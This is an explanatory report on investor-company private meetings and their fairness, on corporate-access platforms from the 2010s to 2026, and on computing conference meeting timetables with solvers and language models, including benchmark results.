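The study's main limitation is that it covers one firm, which wrote the notes itself and had the right to comment on drafts of the paper. The firm's fund managers also often met companies just after they published results, so some trades may have been prompted by the results. The authors tested for this in the 2023 draft and concluded that the timing of results did not explain the trading. They could not rule out that the firm requested some meetings because it was already thinking of buying or selling.

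### What companies gain

Managers behave as if meetings are useful. The chief executive in Solomon and Soltes' study attended 831 of the 935 meetings and spent about 15 days a year travelling to see investors. Bradley and colleagues cite a survey in which investor relations officers at 610 companies ranked non-deal roadshows second among 12 ways of reaching institutions, behind earnings calls. But the survey measures opinion, and these officers may favour roadshows because organising them is part of their job.

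The best evidence on ownership comes from the data on jet flights in the 2012 draft. Institutions in a metropolitan area tended to own more of a company after its managers began flying there, and less after the flights stopped. Meeting managers in person may have persuaded the institutions to invest. But managers may also have started visiting a city because funds there had begun to buy, and stopped because the funds had sold. The findings fit both explanations.

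The evidence on the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing a company, is less direct. Bushee and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies that made costly commitments to openness had a lower cost of capital, and they suggest that regular visits to investors could signal such a commitment. However, a private meeting informs fewer people than a published report. Traders who suspect that others are better informed may trade less or demand a better price, which would make the shares harder to trade. In theory, private meetings could therefore raise or lower a company's cost of capital.

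The benefits probably also depend on the business. The jet study found that companies flew to financial centres more often if they had many intangible assets, such as brands or patents, which financial accounts describe poorly. *Sell-side Bus Tours* (Bradley, Jame and Williams, 2024) found that brokers running tours of company headquarters tend to choose firms with more tangible assets. Managers and brokers seem to choose the format based on what investors need to see or hear.

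A meeting can also go badly for the company. The Wall Street Journal (2015) reported that shares in the retailer J.C. Penney fell 15% after some investors disliked the chief executive's body language at a breakfast meeting in September 2013. Carillion's chairman also hurt his company's shares in a meeting, though other shareholders might have welcomed the warning that investors there received.

### Who loses when access is private

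Every trading gain from a meeting comes at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade, who may be a small investor with no chance to attend. This is why critics call the meetings unfair. Solomon and Soltes argue that private meetings undermine Regulation FD's aim of equal access to information, even when nobody breaks the rule.

In their data, access depended less on an investor's total size than on its value to the company and the bank. Investors that traded frequently were more than twice as likely to get a meeting as those that traded rarely, which is consistent with commissions paying for access. Owning a larger stake in the company also helped. The investor's total assets made no clear difference once such factors were accounted for. An ordinary saver with a few hundred shares neither owns a large stake nor generates much commission, so the objection still applies to small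 investors.

Bradley and colleagues found signs of harm to individual investors, whose trades predicted later prices less well in the weeks after a roadshow, but not after a conference. Brokers publish conference dates but usually keep roadshows quiet, so individuals may trade during a roadshow week without knowing they are at a disadvantage. Conferences also allow less time for private questions, which could explain part of the difference.

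A more serious charge is that managers reveal material nonpublic information. An article published by the Shareholder Forum (2017) argues that weak rules and enforcement let managers tip off favoured investors with impunity. Park and Soltes (2017) arranged for a researcher to sit in on private discussions at two companies. Quartz reported that investors asked 1,200 questions, some of which sought information whose disclosure could violate securities rules.

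Investors who ask for such information do not always get it, though. Becht and colleagues searched their 4,700 notes and confirmed that it had been shared in only 17, on subjects such as a takeover or the next day's results. They found no trading by the funds around those meetings. People may have chosen not to write some things down. Britain also requires companies to publish price-sensitive news as soon as possible, so British managers may have fewer secrets to reveal than American ones.

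Defenders of private meetings reply that investors mostly use them to understand already public information. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Interplay Between Private Meetings with Investors and Subsequent Earnings Announcements* describes investors seeking managers' feedback and a deeper understanding of published material. Bushee and colleagues give an example from an invitation-only conference in 2007, where someone asked the finance chief of Del Monte, a food company, why tuna supplies were low. He answered that the fish were swimming below the nets and that the problem should pass within two months. Most listeners could not use this answer, but an analyst who had already worked out how tuna supplies affected Del Monte's profits could use it to improve a forecast.

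On this view, investors profit from their own work, and that work makes share prices more accurate. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation similarly describes general discussions between shareholders and managers as essential to efficient markets.

The reply explains why the meetings can be both legal and useful, but it doesn't remove the inequality. A private investor could have done the same homework on tuna and still had no way to ask the question. Solomon and Soltes suggest publishing transcripts, which would have given everyone the answer. But managers might become more guarded, and a transcript wouldn't show the body language that some investors come to see. An analyst told Fortune (2016) that he watches for executives who tense up at a question or glance at their finance chief. Publishing the dates of roadshows, as Bradley and colleagues' results suggest, would achieve less, but it would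 cost almost nothing and at least warn other investors that the meetings were taking place.

### Whether AI changes the value of a meeting

AI can now read a company's filings in seconds, which could make meetings less valuable, because investors who get good answers from public documents have fewer questions to ask. It could also make meetings more valuable because, as Axle argues, if every investor can get the same answers, a private conversation becomes one of the few remaining sources of an advantage.

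The closest experiment supports the idea that better reading leads to more questions. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,105 Chinese companies that held online question sessions after publishing their annual reports. The researchers added a link to a five-point AI summary of the report for 762 randomly chosen companies. Those companies received 19.9 questions on average, compared with 14.3 for the rest, and the researchers estimate that the link increased the number of questions by 46%. Managers at the companies with summaries also gave longer answers with more figures.

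The researchers assigned the summaries at random, so this study avoids the selection problem in the others. But its setting was very different from a one-on-one meeting. The sessions were public, most participants were private individuals, and the extra questions came largely from people who had asked none the year before. A hedge fund analyst who already knows the annual report may benefit less from a five-bullet summary.

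Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) found that analysts who adopted an AI platform from the data company FactSet used 40% more distinct sources in their reports, so investors may arrive at meetings better briefed. However, *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that after ChatGPT launched, companies whose disclosures AI processed more heavily voluntarily disclosed less. That would leave more for investors to ask about in private.

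None of these three studies measures the value of a private meeting. The studies that do use data ending between 2008 and 2019, when people still did most of the reading, so their estimates could now be too high or too low. The work by Becht and colleagues suggests one possible change, since an asset manager could use a language model on its own meeting notes, as they did, and perhaps act on more of the meetings that its funds used to ignore.

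## Online platforms for investor meetings, from the 2010s to today

An investor who wants to meet a company's managers first has to find out when they are travelling. Brokers email their clients about roadshows and conferences, so a fund with many brokers gets many emails. To make this easier, some startups in the 2010s gathered brokers' events into a shared calendar, which left the brokers in charge of the meetings. Others let companies and investors arrange meetings without a broker. The calendars lasted better, probably because they also helped brokers get paid.

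### Shared calendars of brokers' events

Former hedge fund analysts founded A2 Access, which put the events of more than 140 brokers into one calendar. More than 200 hedge funds and asset managers were using A2 Access when Dealogic, which sells data and software to investment banks, bought it in August 2015 (Dealogic, 2015). Dealogic didn't say in its announcement whether brokers or investors paid for the service.

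WeConvene started in Hong Kong in 2012 and went live in June 2014. IR Magazine's *WeConvene buys Extel as it launches online platform* (2014) describes how the service sent brokers' events to investors in real time. Investors could filter the events by stock or sector and rate the meetings they attended. The basic service was free, and firms paid for a fuller version.

Corpaxe still runs a shared calendar, which lists about 10,000 events at any time. Its *The Buy-Side’s Best Partner* reports more than 130,000 events a year, so an average event would stay on the calendar for about four weeks. The list is too long for an analyst to follow, so the software picks out events that match each user's own list of companies. *Supporting Sell-Side Success* describes the service as free for brokers, which suggests that the investor firms pay for it.

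These calendars soon became part of how investors paid brokers. In July 2016 A2 added a record of the services each investor had received and a broker vote based on that record, according to Dealogic's *A2 launches Broker Vote 2.0* (2016). A fund could then find an event, log its attendance and score the broker in one system. Corpaxe says it now runs 300 broker votes a year and has tracked 45 million interactions. It also claims to hold records of over 80% of all dealings between brokers and investors, but doesn't explain how it knows the total.

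The calendars showed investors, for example, that a finance chief would be in Boston on Tuesday, but the bank's staff still had to do the hardest work, allocating the slots and building the timetable.

### Meetings without a broker

Michael Hufton, a former fund manager, launched ingage in Britain in January 2014, a few months before the ban on using client commissions to pay for access took effect. Ingage's launch statement describes an online marketplace where every investor could see the meetings on offer and companies chose whom to meet. Both sides paid a subscription for each user. The asset manager Fidelity, the energy network company National Grid and the oil producer Tullow Oil tested the platform.

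Investors could also ask for a meeting when no roadshow was planned. As Hufton explained in IR Magazine's *Accessing the tech behind ingage* (2014), an investor would press a button to register interest in a company. Once 10 or 20 institutions had done so, the company could plan a trip around them. It could also use the list to fill gaps in a roadshow it had already arranged.

Meetyl, an American service dating from 2012, suggested matches using an algorithm that compared each company's sector, size and region with the interests investors had entered. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Tha, said in IR Magazine's *The CEO of alternative corporate access provider Meetyl talks changing regulation* that investors paid nothing and companies could pay for extra analysis. He presented the free service as a way for investors to comply with the new British and European rules.

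Closir, a London startup, focused on emerging markets, where fewer brokers follow each company. IR Magazine's *Closir launches beta for emerging markets corporate access* (2015) reported that the platform's test version linked Russian companies with investors in London and New York, 120 firms in all. Closir gives companies a free basic plan and charges for analytics and tools for finding investors. Investors can keep a wish list of companies, and Closir says it chases companies for a reply.

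On all three services, the company's investor relations team had to choose among the requests, book rooms and plan the route, work that a bank's desk would otherwise have done. Software could help with some of this. Meetyl (2016), for example, released a redesign that divided each city into zones so that companies could group nearby meetings. But Tha acknowledged that larger teams had more capacity to find investors themselves, and that a team of one needed tools to make up the difference.

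### What became of the firms

Dealogic absorbed A2 into a wider product that combined A2's calendar, tracking and votes with a system for ordering newly issued shares (Dealogic, 2017). The company said this product linked more than 250 investment firms with 150 brokers. In late 2025, Dealogic's home page still mentioned connecting banks and investment firms on events, but no longer used the A2 name.

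Visible Alpha, a research platform whose backers included Bank of America Merrill Lynch, Citi, Morgan Stanley and UBS, acquired a similar calendar called ONEaccess. A-Team Insight reported that ONEaccess had 185 sell-side and 150 buy-side clients. Large banks therefore had a financial interest in one of the calendars that listed their events.

WeConvene changed direction more than once. At its launch it bought Extel, a survey business that ranks brokers, planning to combine investors' ratings of meetings with Extel's rankings. Less than four years later it sold Extel to Euromoney to concentrate on its meeting platform (WeConvene, 2018). In between, it raised $12.5 million, more than Axle's latest round, to expand its sales and development teams (WeConvene, 2017). It also opened the platform to investor relations teams before MiFID II took effect. In November 2020 a financial institution provided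 further funding through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The investor's law firm, WilmerHale (2020), did not name its client.

The direct platforms moved further from their original purpose. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote at company meetings, bought Meetyl in 2014. Glass Lewis (2019) still named Meetyl among its products in March 2019, but its description of itself that June left Meetyl out. The company may have closed Meetyl or just stopped promoting it. Glass Lewis (2022) later launched software, with technology from another firm, Esgaia, that helps investors record and report on their meetings with companies.

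Computershare, which keeps shareholder registers for listed companies, agreed to buy ingage in December 2024. Computershare said ingage had clients in 15 countries by then. Computershare's *Discover ingage, your all-in-one IR CRM platform* now describes ingage as a database in which investor relations teams plan roadshows and log their contacts with investors, and no longer mentions the open marketplace of 2014. Closir was still offering its original service on its website in autumn 2025.

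The two kinds of platform have also become more alike. Corpaxe began as a calendar for brokers, but its *New Tools for Investor Relations Teams* advertises a portal where companies can set up meetings directly, outside the usual roadshows, and invite investors who are watching their shares.

### Video meetings after 2020

The pandemic removed travel, one of the main practical reasons for using a bank. A video roadshow needs no flights or hotels, and a finance chief can speak to investors in London and New York on the same morning. In an April 2020 survey by IHS Markit, a financial data company, fewer than 45% of investor relations teams were holding virtual events, but over 95% thought they were likely to do so within a year. Meetings stayed overwhelmingly virtual until the end of 2021, according to IR Magazine's *Corporate Access* (2022).

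IR Impact's *Making the most of investor meetings and events in the Covid-19 era* (2020) describes a survey in which all the investors wanted virtual one-on-ones to continue and a majority thought virtual events could be about as productive as physical ones. Several also said direct contact with companies was growing alongside brokers' events.

Banks, however, kept their role as hosts by moving their conferences online. OpenExchange's *Corporate Access Conferences & Events* lists the top ten investment banks as clients and gives a total of more than 2,325 virtual conferences. Video saves travel time, but a chief executive still has a limited number of meeting slots, and someone has to decide who gets them.

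Much of the travel has since returned. IR Impact's *How investor relations teams tackled roadshows last year* (2026), based on a survey with Bank of America, found that companies spent an average of 12.1 days on in-person roadshows in 2025 and 5.4 on virtual ones, which made about 31% of roadshow days virtual. Irwin, which sells software to investor relations teams, reported in *The State of Investor Relations in 2026* that 52% of the teams it covered were increasing their in-person meetings, so the virtual share may keep falling.

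WeConvene's *Virtual Corporate Access* gives a very different figure, with about 60% of investor meetings virtual, 30% in person and the rest mixed. Both figures could be right, because WeConvene counts meetings of every kind, including short follow-up calls, which are easy to hold on video and may not be part of a roadshow. But WeConvene cites no source for its numbers, so the roadshow survey is better evidence of what lasted.

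Investors were divided over virtual meetings even while video calls were still common. In IR Magazine's *Buy side more likely to take virtual meetings, shows new research* (2022), 35% of investors were more willing to take a meeting if it was virtual, 31% preferred to meet in person and 34% said it made no difference.

### Why direct contact did not displace the banks

The best argument for direct contact is that a company should choose its own investors. Solomon and Soltes' records suggest that banks tend to favour clients that trade often. A company looking for shareholders who will stay for ten years may prefer to give a slot to a pension fund that hardly trades. It can do so if it receives the requests itself, and it also sees those that a bank would have refused on its behalf.

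Direct meetings would also settle much of the dispute over client money, because nobody would have to pay a broker. That was a large part of Hufton's case for ingage. In IR Impact's *Investor Forum signs up to ingage* (2015), Andy Griffiths of the Investor Forum, a British group that helps shareholders act together, welcomed a simple link between companies and investors without "all the brokers and the banks".

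IR Magazine's *IROs most satisfied with direct engagement* found in a 2021 survey that investor relations officers clearly preferred arranging meetings directly to any other method, though they arranged only 42% of their meetings that way in North America and 28% in Asia, where brokers arranged most of the rest. Small companies had the highest share of direct meetings. AFME's claim that small companies depend more on brokers could still be true, since a company that few brokers follow has to find investors itself.

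These figures also show that direct contact became common without a special platform. A fund that owns 3% of a company can email the company's investor relations team. A marketplace is more useful to investors and companies that don't know each other, but they also have less reason to agree to a meeting.

Cost also favoured the banks, especially in the United States. An American fund can pay for a broker's meeting out of client commissions, but it would probably have had to pay for an ingage subscription with its own money. Meetyl avoided this by charging only companies, but companies were used to brokers who recovered the cost of a roadshow from investors. Tha said change was faster in Europe, which makes sense because the rules there had made brokers' meetings harder to pay for.

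A bank also supplies staff who can call 50 investors, rebook a car and find someone to fill a cancelled slot, which a company with one investor relations officer would struggle to do. Conferences are even harder to replace, because an investor who will travel to see eight companies in a day might not travel to see one. A company that leaves its bank out of a roadshow may also worry about losing the goodwill of the bank's analyst, whose recommendation other investors read. Bradley and colleagues' findings on analysts' optimism suggest that this worry is reasonable.

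The direct platforms were also built on the assumption that investors were short of meetings, which may no longer be true. In a survey of 65 investment professionals commissioned by Irwin and described in its *The State of Corporate Access in 2026*, 80% said they were offered more meetings than they could use. In Irwin's *What the Buy-Side Really Wants From Corporate Access in 2026*, Matthew Cooke, a portfolio manager at Legal & General, says he limits himself to two a day to leave time to prepare. The survey sample is small, and popular companies still turn investors away. But if the finding holds more widely, a service that mainly creates more meetings has limited appeal, and a salesperson who knows which meetings an investor would want is more valuable.

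### What specialist products offer in 2026

Most of today's products help one side do its existing work, and several are for banks. S&P Global sells banks BigDough, which covers roadshows, conferences and the investor's later evaluation of the service. Tier1 Events, now part of the financial software company SS&C, gives a bank's clients a portal for finding and booking events, and copies the bookings into their Outlook calendars.

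WeConvene now pays more attention to record-keeping. Its guide for investor relations teams, *Corporate Access Technology*, recommends software that records who requested, confirmed and attended each meeting, and when, in case a regulator asks. The guide also advises buyers to ask vendors for evidence of time saved compared with email and spreadsheets, but gives none for WeConvene's own product.

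The table compares what these two vendors advertise with the functions that Axle announced in January 2024 and has added to its description since.

| Function | Tier1 Events | WeConvene | Axle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client records | Uses the bank's records in Salesforce | Connects to Salesforce and to investor relations systems | Includes its own client database |
| Finding investors | Suggests clients from the bank's data, including broker votes | Ranks investors for limited management time | Targeted marketing of events |
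| Scheduling | Roadshow timetables, itineraries and conference places | Roadshows across several cities and brokers | Roadshows, conferences and post-earnings callbacks |
| After the meeting | Feedback and reports on what each client used | Record of requests and attendance | Check-in, reports and a tool for valuing access |

Axle's product has much the same listed functions as the others. Any advantage would have to come from how well it does each task or how well the parts work together, which the list doesn't show. The clearest difference is in the first row. A bank with years of client records in Salesforce can add Tier1 Events without moving the records, but to use Axle it would have to transfer them or keep two systems synchronized.

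None of these descriptions explains how the software would choose among 40 requests for eight meeting slots. Tier1 leaves the decision to staff, while InvitePeople's matching program automates it. Pareto Securities, a Nordic investment bank and InvitePeople customer that helped develop the program, predicts on InvitePeople's website that it "will be game-changing".

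## How a conference meeting schedule is computed

After allocation, a conference desk has to find a time for each granted meeting, a step called timetabling. The two decisions depend on each other, because a granted request is useless if the investor and the company share no free slot.

Software can make both decisions at once if someone first states the problem as variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise. It can then pass the problem to a solver, a program that searches for the best solution.

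### The problem in symbols

For each investor firm *i*, company *c* and time slot *t*, let x(i, c, t) equal 1 if the investor meets the company in that slot and 0 if not. Each request also has a weight, w(i, c), which is a number for how much the bank wants to grant it. The solver chooses the ones and zeros that make this total as large as possible:

total = sum of w(i, c) × x(i, c, t) over all investors, companies and slots

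Three constraints rule out impossible timetables. In the table, a(c, t) is 1 if company c is available in slot t and 0 if it isn't, and b(i, t) is defined the same way for investor i.

| Constraint | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A requested meeting happens at most once | For every i and c, the sum of x(i, c, t) over t is at most 1 |
| A company has at most one meeting at a time, and none while it is away | For every c and t, the sum of x(i, c, t) over i is at most a(c, t) |
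| An investor has at most one meeting at a time, and none while it is away | For every i and t, the sum of x(i, c, t) over c is at most b(i, t) |

The desk can adapt these rules to most conditions at a real conference. If a company agrees to see groups of up to six in the last slot, a(c, t) becomes 6 for that slot. If an investor firm sends three people who can split up, b(i, t) becomes 3. A keynote speech at ten o'clock makes a(c, t) zero for that hour. A conference with 100 companies, 20 requests for each and eight slots would have 16,000 variables.

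Schools have used nearly the same formulation for decades, with teachers and classes in place of companies and investors. *A Survey of Automated Timetabling* (Schaerf, 1995) describes several versions. The main difference is that a school must schedule every lesson, while a bank can refuse a meeting.

### When everyone is free all day

For example, a conference might have two companies, A and B, two slots, and three investors who make five requests. Investor 1 wants to see A (weight 9) and B (weight 8), Investor 2 wants only A (weight 7), and Investor 3 wants A (weight 6) and B (weight 2).

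If everyone is free in both slots, the desk can choose the meetings before assigning times. Each company can take two meetings, so A takes its two heaviest requests, 9 and 7, and B takes both of its requests, 8 and 2, for a total weight of 26. The desk is then certain to find times for all four meetings.

The guarantee comes from a theorem that the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig proved in 1916. The timetable can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each company and each investor, and a line for each granted meeting, coloured according to its slot. A timetable works if no two lines at the same dot share a colour. Kőnig showed that when every line runs between two separate groups, such as companies and investors, the number of colours needed is the largest number of lines at any one dot. So if no company or investor has more meetings than there are slots, a timetable exists.

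The usual proof is also a method for building the timetable. Suppose the desk wants to add a meeting between Company A and Investor 1, but they have no free slot in common. A is free at ten o'clock and Investor 1 at eleven. The desk moves A's eleven o'clock meeting to ten. If the investor in that meeting is already busy at ten, the desk moves that investor's ten o'clock meeting to eleven, and so on. This chain of moves reaches investors only through their eleven o'clock meetings, and Investor 1 doesn't have one, so Investor 1's meetings stay where they are. When the chain ends, A and Investor 1 are both free at eleven.

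A computer can do this quickly even for a very large event. It can also quickly find the heaviest set of requests that gives nobody too many meetings, so the whole problem is easy when everyone is free in every time slot.

### When an investor has to leave early

The chain of swaps works only if everyone in it can move between ten and eleven. If one investor has a flight at half past ten, the method fails, and there may be no possible timetable. For instance, if two investors can attend only the first slot, they can't both meet the same company alone, even if each has only one meeting.

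Suppose that Investor 1 in the example can now attend only the first slot. The plan worth 26 gave Investor 1 two meetings, so one has to be dropped. Moving Investor 1 to B frees a place at A for Investor 3 and gives a total of 23. Keeping Investor 1's meeting with A instead, although it is the heavier request, leaves B with an empty slot and limits the total to 18.

| Timetable | A, slot 1 | A, slot 2 | B, slot 1 | B, slot 2 | Total |
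|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is free | Investor 1 (9) | Investor 2 (7) | Investor 3 (2) | Investor 1 (8) | 26 |
| Investor 1 leaves early and keeps A | Investor 1 (9) | Investor 2 (7) | Investor 3 (2) | Empty | 18 |
| Investor 1 leaves early and moves to B | Investor 3 (6) | Investor 2 (7) | Investor 1 (8) | Investor 3 (2) | 23 |

The better plan leaves out the request with the highest weight. A person could spot this with two companies, but with 100, one early departure can cause a long chain of changes to other meetings.

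Shimon Even, Alon Itai and Adi Shamir proved in 1976 that timetabling with restricted availability is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Schaerf notes that the three also found a fast method for a restricted case, in which one side is always available and each person on the other side can attend exactly two periods. That would cover a conference where the companies stay all day and every investor is available for exactly two slots, which is rare.

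Early timetabling programs mostly copied how people make timetables by hand. SCHOLA, a system in Schaerf's survey, put the most constrained lesson into the period that other lessons needed least, and moved an earlier lesson when it got stuck. Such rules of thumb are fast and often good enough, but they can't show how far the result is from the best possible timetable.

In the example, a solver might first find the plan worth 23, then test plans in which Investor 1 meets A. That choice rules out Investor 1's meeting with B and leaves one place at A, so the total can't exceed 9 + 7 + 2 = 18. The solver can discard those plans without examining them one by one. By ruling out large groups of plans in this way, it can prove that no plan is worth more than 23.

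### How the weights decide who gets in

The solver takes the weights as given, so whoever sets them largely decides who meets whom. Suppose everyone is free again and the bank doubles Investor 3's weights, to 12 for A and 4 for B, because Investor 3 is its largest client. The best plan now gives A's two slots to Investors 1 and 3, for a total of 33, and Investor 2 gets no meeting.

Doubling was far more than the bank needed. A 17% bonus raises Investor 3's weight at A above 7, which is enough for Investor 2 to lose the place there. Nobody at the bank has to decide to refuse Investor 2, and staff can't tell from the finished timetable that the bonus is why Investor 2 missed out.

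The desk can limit this by also requiring at least one meeting for every investor. The best plan then gives A's slots to Investors 2 and 3 and B's slots to Investors 1 and 3. Under the bank's own weights, this plan totals 31 points, down from 33 without the requirement. Investor 1 bears most of the loss because it no longer meets with A.

Judging by Solomon and Soltes' records, banks already favour clients that trade often. A solver would let them do this more consistently, or could let a company give more weight to the long-term shareholders it wants to meet. Both policies would be set out as numbers, which are easier to inspect than a salesperson's judgement.

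### Tests on real business events

The best published tests come from business-to-business events, where companies meet possible partners, customers or investors. In *Constraint Solving Approaches to the Business-to-Business Meeting Scheduling Problem* (2022), Bofill, Coll and colleagues used 20 test problems. Five came from real events, and the researchers made the other 15 by changing the number of meetings, tables or unavailable slots.

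An organiser had already chosen the meetings, so these tests covered only timetabling. The solver had to place every meeting and leave as few gaps as possible in people's days, because participants with gaps tend to leave early and miss their later meetings. For fairness, no participant could have over two more gaps than any other.

These events are in one way harder to schedule than an investor conference. Any participant can ask to meet any other, so Kőnig's theorem doesn't apply. For example, three people who all want to meet each other have only two meetings each but need three time slots.

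The researchers compared three ways of stating and solving the problem. Maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, turns it into true-or-false statements, some compulsory and some merely desirable, such as "this person has no gap here". Constraint programming uses richer rules about whole sequences of meetings. Integer programming uses sums and inequalities like those in the table of constraints above. These are the times each approach took to find the best timetable for the five real events and prove that it was the best:

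| Meetings | Participants | Slots | MaxSAT | Constraint programming | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42 | 8 | 0.1 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 154 | 70 | 21 | 2.5 seconds | 48 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 180 | 47 | 10 | 0.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 237 | 60 | 10 | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 302 | 78 | 22 | 5.1 seconds | 15 minutes | Unfinished after 2 hours |

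MaxSAT solved all 20 problems, each in under 25 seconds. Constraint programming solved 18 and integer programming solved 14. The number of meetings is a poor predictor of difficulty, since constraint programming took far longer on the event with 154 meetings than on the one with 302.

The constraint programming model builds on *A Comparative Study of MIP and CP Formulations* (Pesant, Rix and Rousseau, 2015). It has one variable for each participant and slot, whose value is the meeting that the participant attends in that slot. This makes gaps easy to count, because each person's day is a single sequence. Bofill and colleagues credit Pesant, Rix and Rousseau with showing that this choice suits constraint programming much better than a variable for each meeting. The comparison may be a little unfair to the earlier work, because its original search strategy wasn't available in the software used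 for the later tests.

How the rules are written matters almost as much as the choice of solver. The first MaxSAT version solved only 15 of the 20 problems. The researchers then added two rules that the others already implied, one of which limits the number of busy people in a slot to twice the number of tables. These rules excluded no valid timetable, but they let the solver detect dead ends sooner, and it solved all 20.

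Bofill and colleagues also made 180 variants of these problems, some harder and some easier, and MaxSAT settled all of them in under three minutes. Two sets of variants show the risk of making commitments before computing the timetable. In one, the researchers fixed some meetings at random times in advance. The event with 154 meetings originally needed no gaps, but it needed at least 20 when a fifth of its meetings were fixed and at least 49 when two fifths were. In the other, they made 0.7% of participants' slots unavailable at random, and 14 of the 20 problems became impossible because some participants had as many meetings as slots and could not lose even one. A bank can avoid this by letting the solver drop the least valuable meeting, as the formulation above does.

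These events are smaller than a large investor conference. RBC's, with an estimated 800 meetings, would be more than twice the size of the largest one tested, and the bank would also have to choose which meeting requests to grant. But solvers have time to spare if the largest real event takes five seconds, because a desk can wait an hour for a timetable that would otherwise take it days.

### A language model that writes the schedule

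The simplest way to use a language model is to give it all the requests and rules and ask for a timetable. The model has to keep track of every constraint as it writes, and a single clash makes the timetable invalid.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 language models, without tools, on 1,132 standard scheduling problems written in ordinary English. A separate program checked each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of the problems and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 29.5%. None of the others reached 26%, and the average was 15.2%.

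The results varied widely with the type of problem. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the factory problems, in which jobs pass through machines in a fixed order. University timetabling is the closest to conference scheduling, because it also involves rooms, unavailable periods and people who can't be in two places at once. The 13 models produced only three valid timetables in 273 attempts at the 21 timetabling problems.

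The wording also affected the answers. On a matched set of 470 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.0% with plain wording to 61.5% when the researchers changed the order of the rules, the names and the phrasing together. Changing only the order of the rules made five weaker models break noticeably more or fewer rules on individual problems. This would be a nuisance for a bank, because clients' requests arrive in no set order.

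A valid schedule could still be bad. GPT-5.5's typical valid answer to the plain versions was 4.3% worse than the best known answer, but a few were so bad that the average was 747% worse.

The newest model in these tests dates from April 2026, and all the models ran at their default settings, so later models with more time to reason could do much better. A bank would still need a separate program to check the timetable, and it would have no proof that the model's timetable was the best possible.

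### A language model that writes the constraints

In a second design, the model translates instructions into variables and constraints, and a solver searches for a timetable that satisfies them. The model doesn't have to schedule hundreds of meetings itself, but it has to state the problem correctly. If it leaves out the rule that an investor departs at noon, the solver may put that investor in a two o'clock meeting and report that the timetable is optimal.

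*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared the approaches on 300 of the factory and project problems. The models wrote either the schedule itself or code for a solver. As a third method, some smaller models described the problem in a language with just seven kinds of statement, and a fixed program turned the description into solver code. The table gives the share of problems for which each method produced a valid schedule.

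| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes solver code | Uses the small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% | 12.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |

A solver helped ten of the 13 models produce valid schedules more often, some by a lot. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, didn't produce valid schedules more often with a solver, but the ones it produced were better. Its typical valid schedule matched the best known result with a solver and was 37% worse without one.

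The small language most helped Qwen, a fairly small model that came close to the best results in the test. It leaves less room for mistakes because the model only has to recognise that something is, for example, a resource with limited capacity, and the fixed program writes the corresponding code. The language also has one statement that forbids a meeting at a given time and another that stops two meetings from overlapping. Both would suit a conference well, but none of the 300 problems used either.

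Even with the best of these results, a desk would get an unusable timetable more than four times in ten. A bank's task is easier than the test, though, because requests and availability mostly arrive through registration forms, which ordinary software can turn into constraints. A language model would be needed only for unusual instructions, such as a request to keep two rival funds out of the same group meeting.

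An earlier system called MeetMate, described in *I Want It That Way* (2023), shows how this might work. Its language model turned each preference for a single meeting into a short piece of code that checked whether a proposed time was acceptable. The paper reports that with GPT-4, 95.8% of the proposed times that the code accepted did fit the preference, and the code accepted 94.0% of the times that fit. The model was worse at judging whether it had enough information to follow an instruction, and was right only about 80% of the time. For example, it can't apply a request to meet "before I leave for vacation" if the calendar doesn't show the vacation.

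MeetMate also inferred the importance of a preference from its wording. In one example, the model ranked a constraint first when the user wrote "need" and fourth when the user wrote "if possible". This is sensible for one person's calendar, but at a conference it would favor investors who write forceful emails, so the bank would do better to set the weights itself.

Even a model that translated 95% of instructions correctly would produce two or three wrong rules, on average, for a conference with 50 special instructions. The desk could catch many of them if the software displayed each new rule in plain words for someone to confirm before the solver ran.

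### A language model that handles the messages

In a third design, forms and ordinary code supply most of the constraints, a solver maintains the timetable, and the language model handles messages with people. For example, when an investor emails that their flight is late, the model requests the new arrival time, enters the change for the solver and drafts messages to everyone affected.

The solver can supply the facts for those messages. If Investor 1 in the example asks why there was no place at Company A, the software can run the problem again with that meeting forced in. The desk then learns that agreeing would lower the total from 23 points to 18 and mean cancelling Investor 3's meeting with A. For changes on the day, the desk can keep the meetings that have already happened fixed and subtract points for each later meeting that moves. Without that penalty, the solver might return an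 equally good timetable in which nearly everyone has a new time.

Meeting requests are often vague, so the agent's questions matter. In a diary study for *I Want It That Way*, 64 employees of a technology company recorded how they would ask for 114 meetings. They left out the length of the meeting 57% of the time and the time frame 28% of the time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents on 216 scenarios in which they have to find a time that suits several people. In half of the scenarios, people don't mention some of their constraints at first, so the agent has to ask.

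Negotiating by message is a poor substitute for using a central timetable, however. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents arrange five meetings, one after another, with three agents in each meeting. Each agent could see only its own calendar and had to negotiate by message. The researchers used a solver to ensure that a complete schedule was always possible, but the seven models they tested placed only 77% to 93% of their meetings when every existing commitment carried the same penalty for being moved, and 77% to 84% when the penalties differed. The agents worked in mixed teams, so each model's score also depends on its partners.

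A bank's desk has an advantage over those agents because investors and companies give it their availability, and it can put it all into one solver. Negotiation would still be useful when the solver can't find an acceptable slot for an important meeting and someone has to be asked to stay an hour longer.

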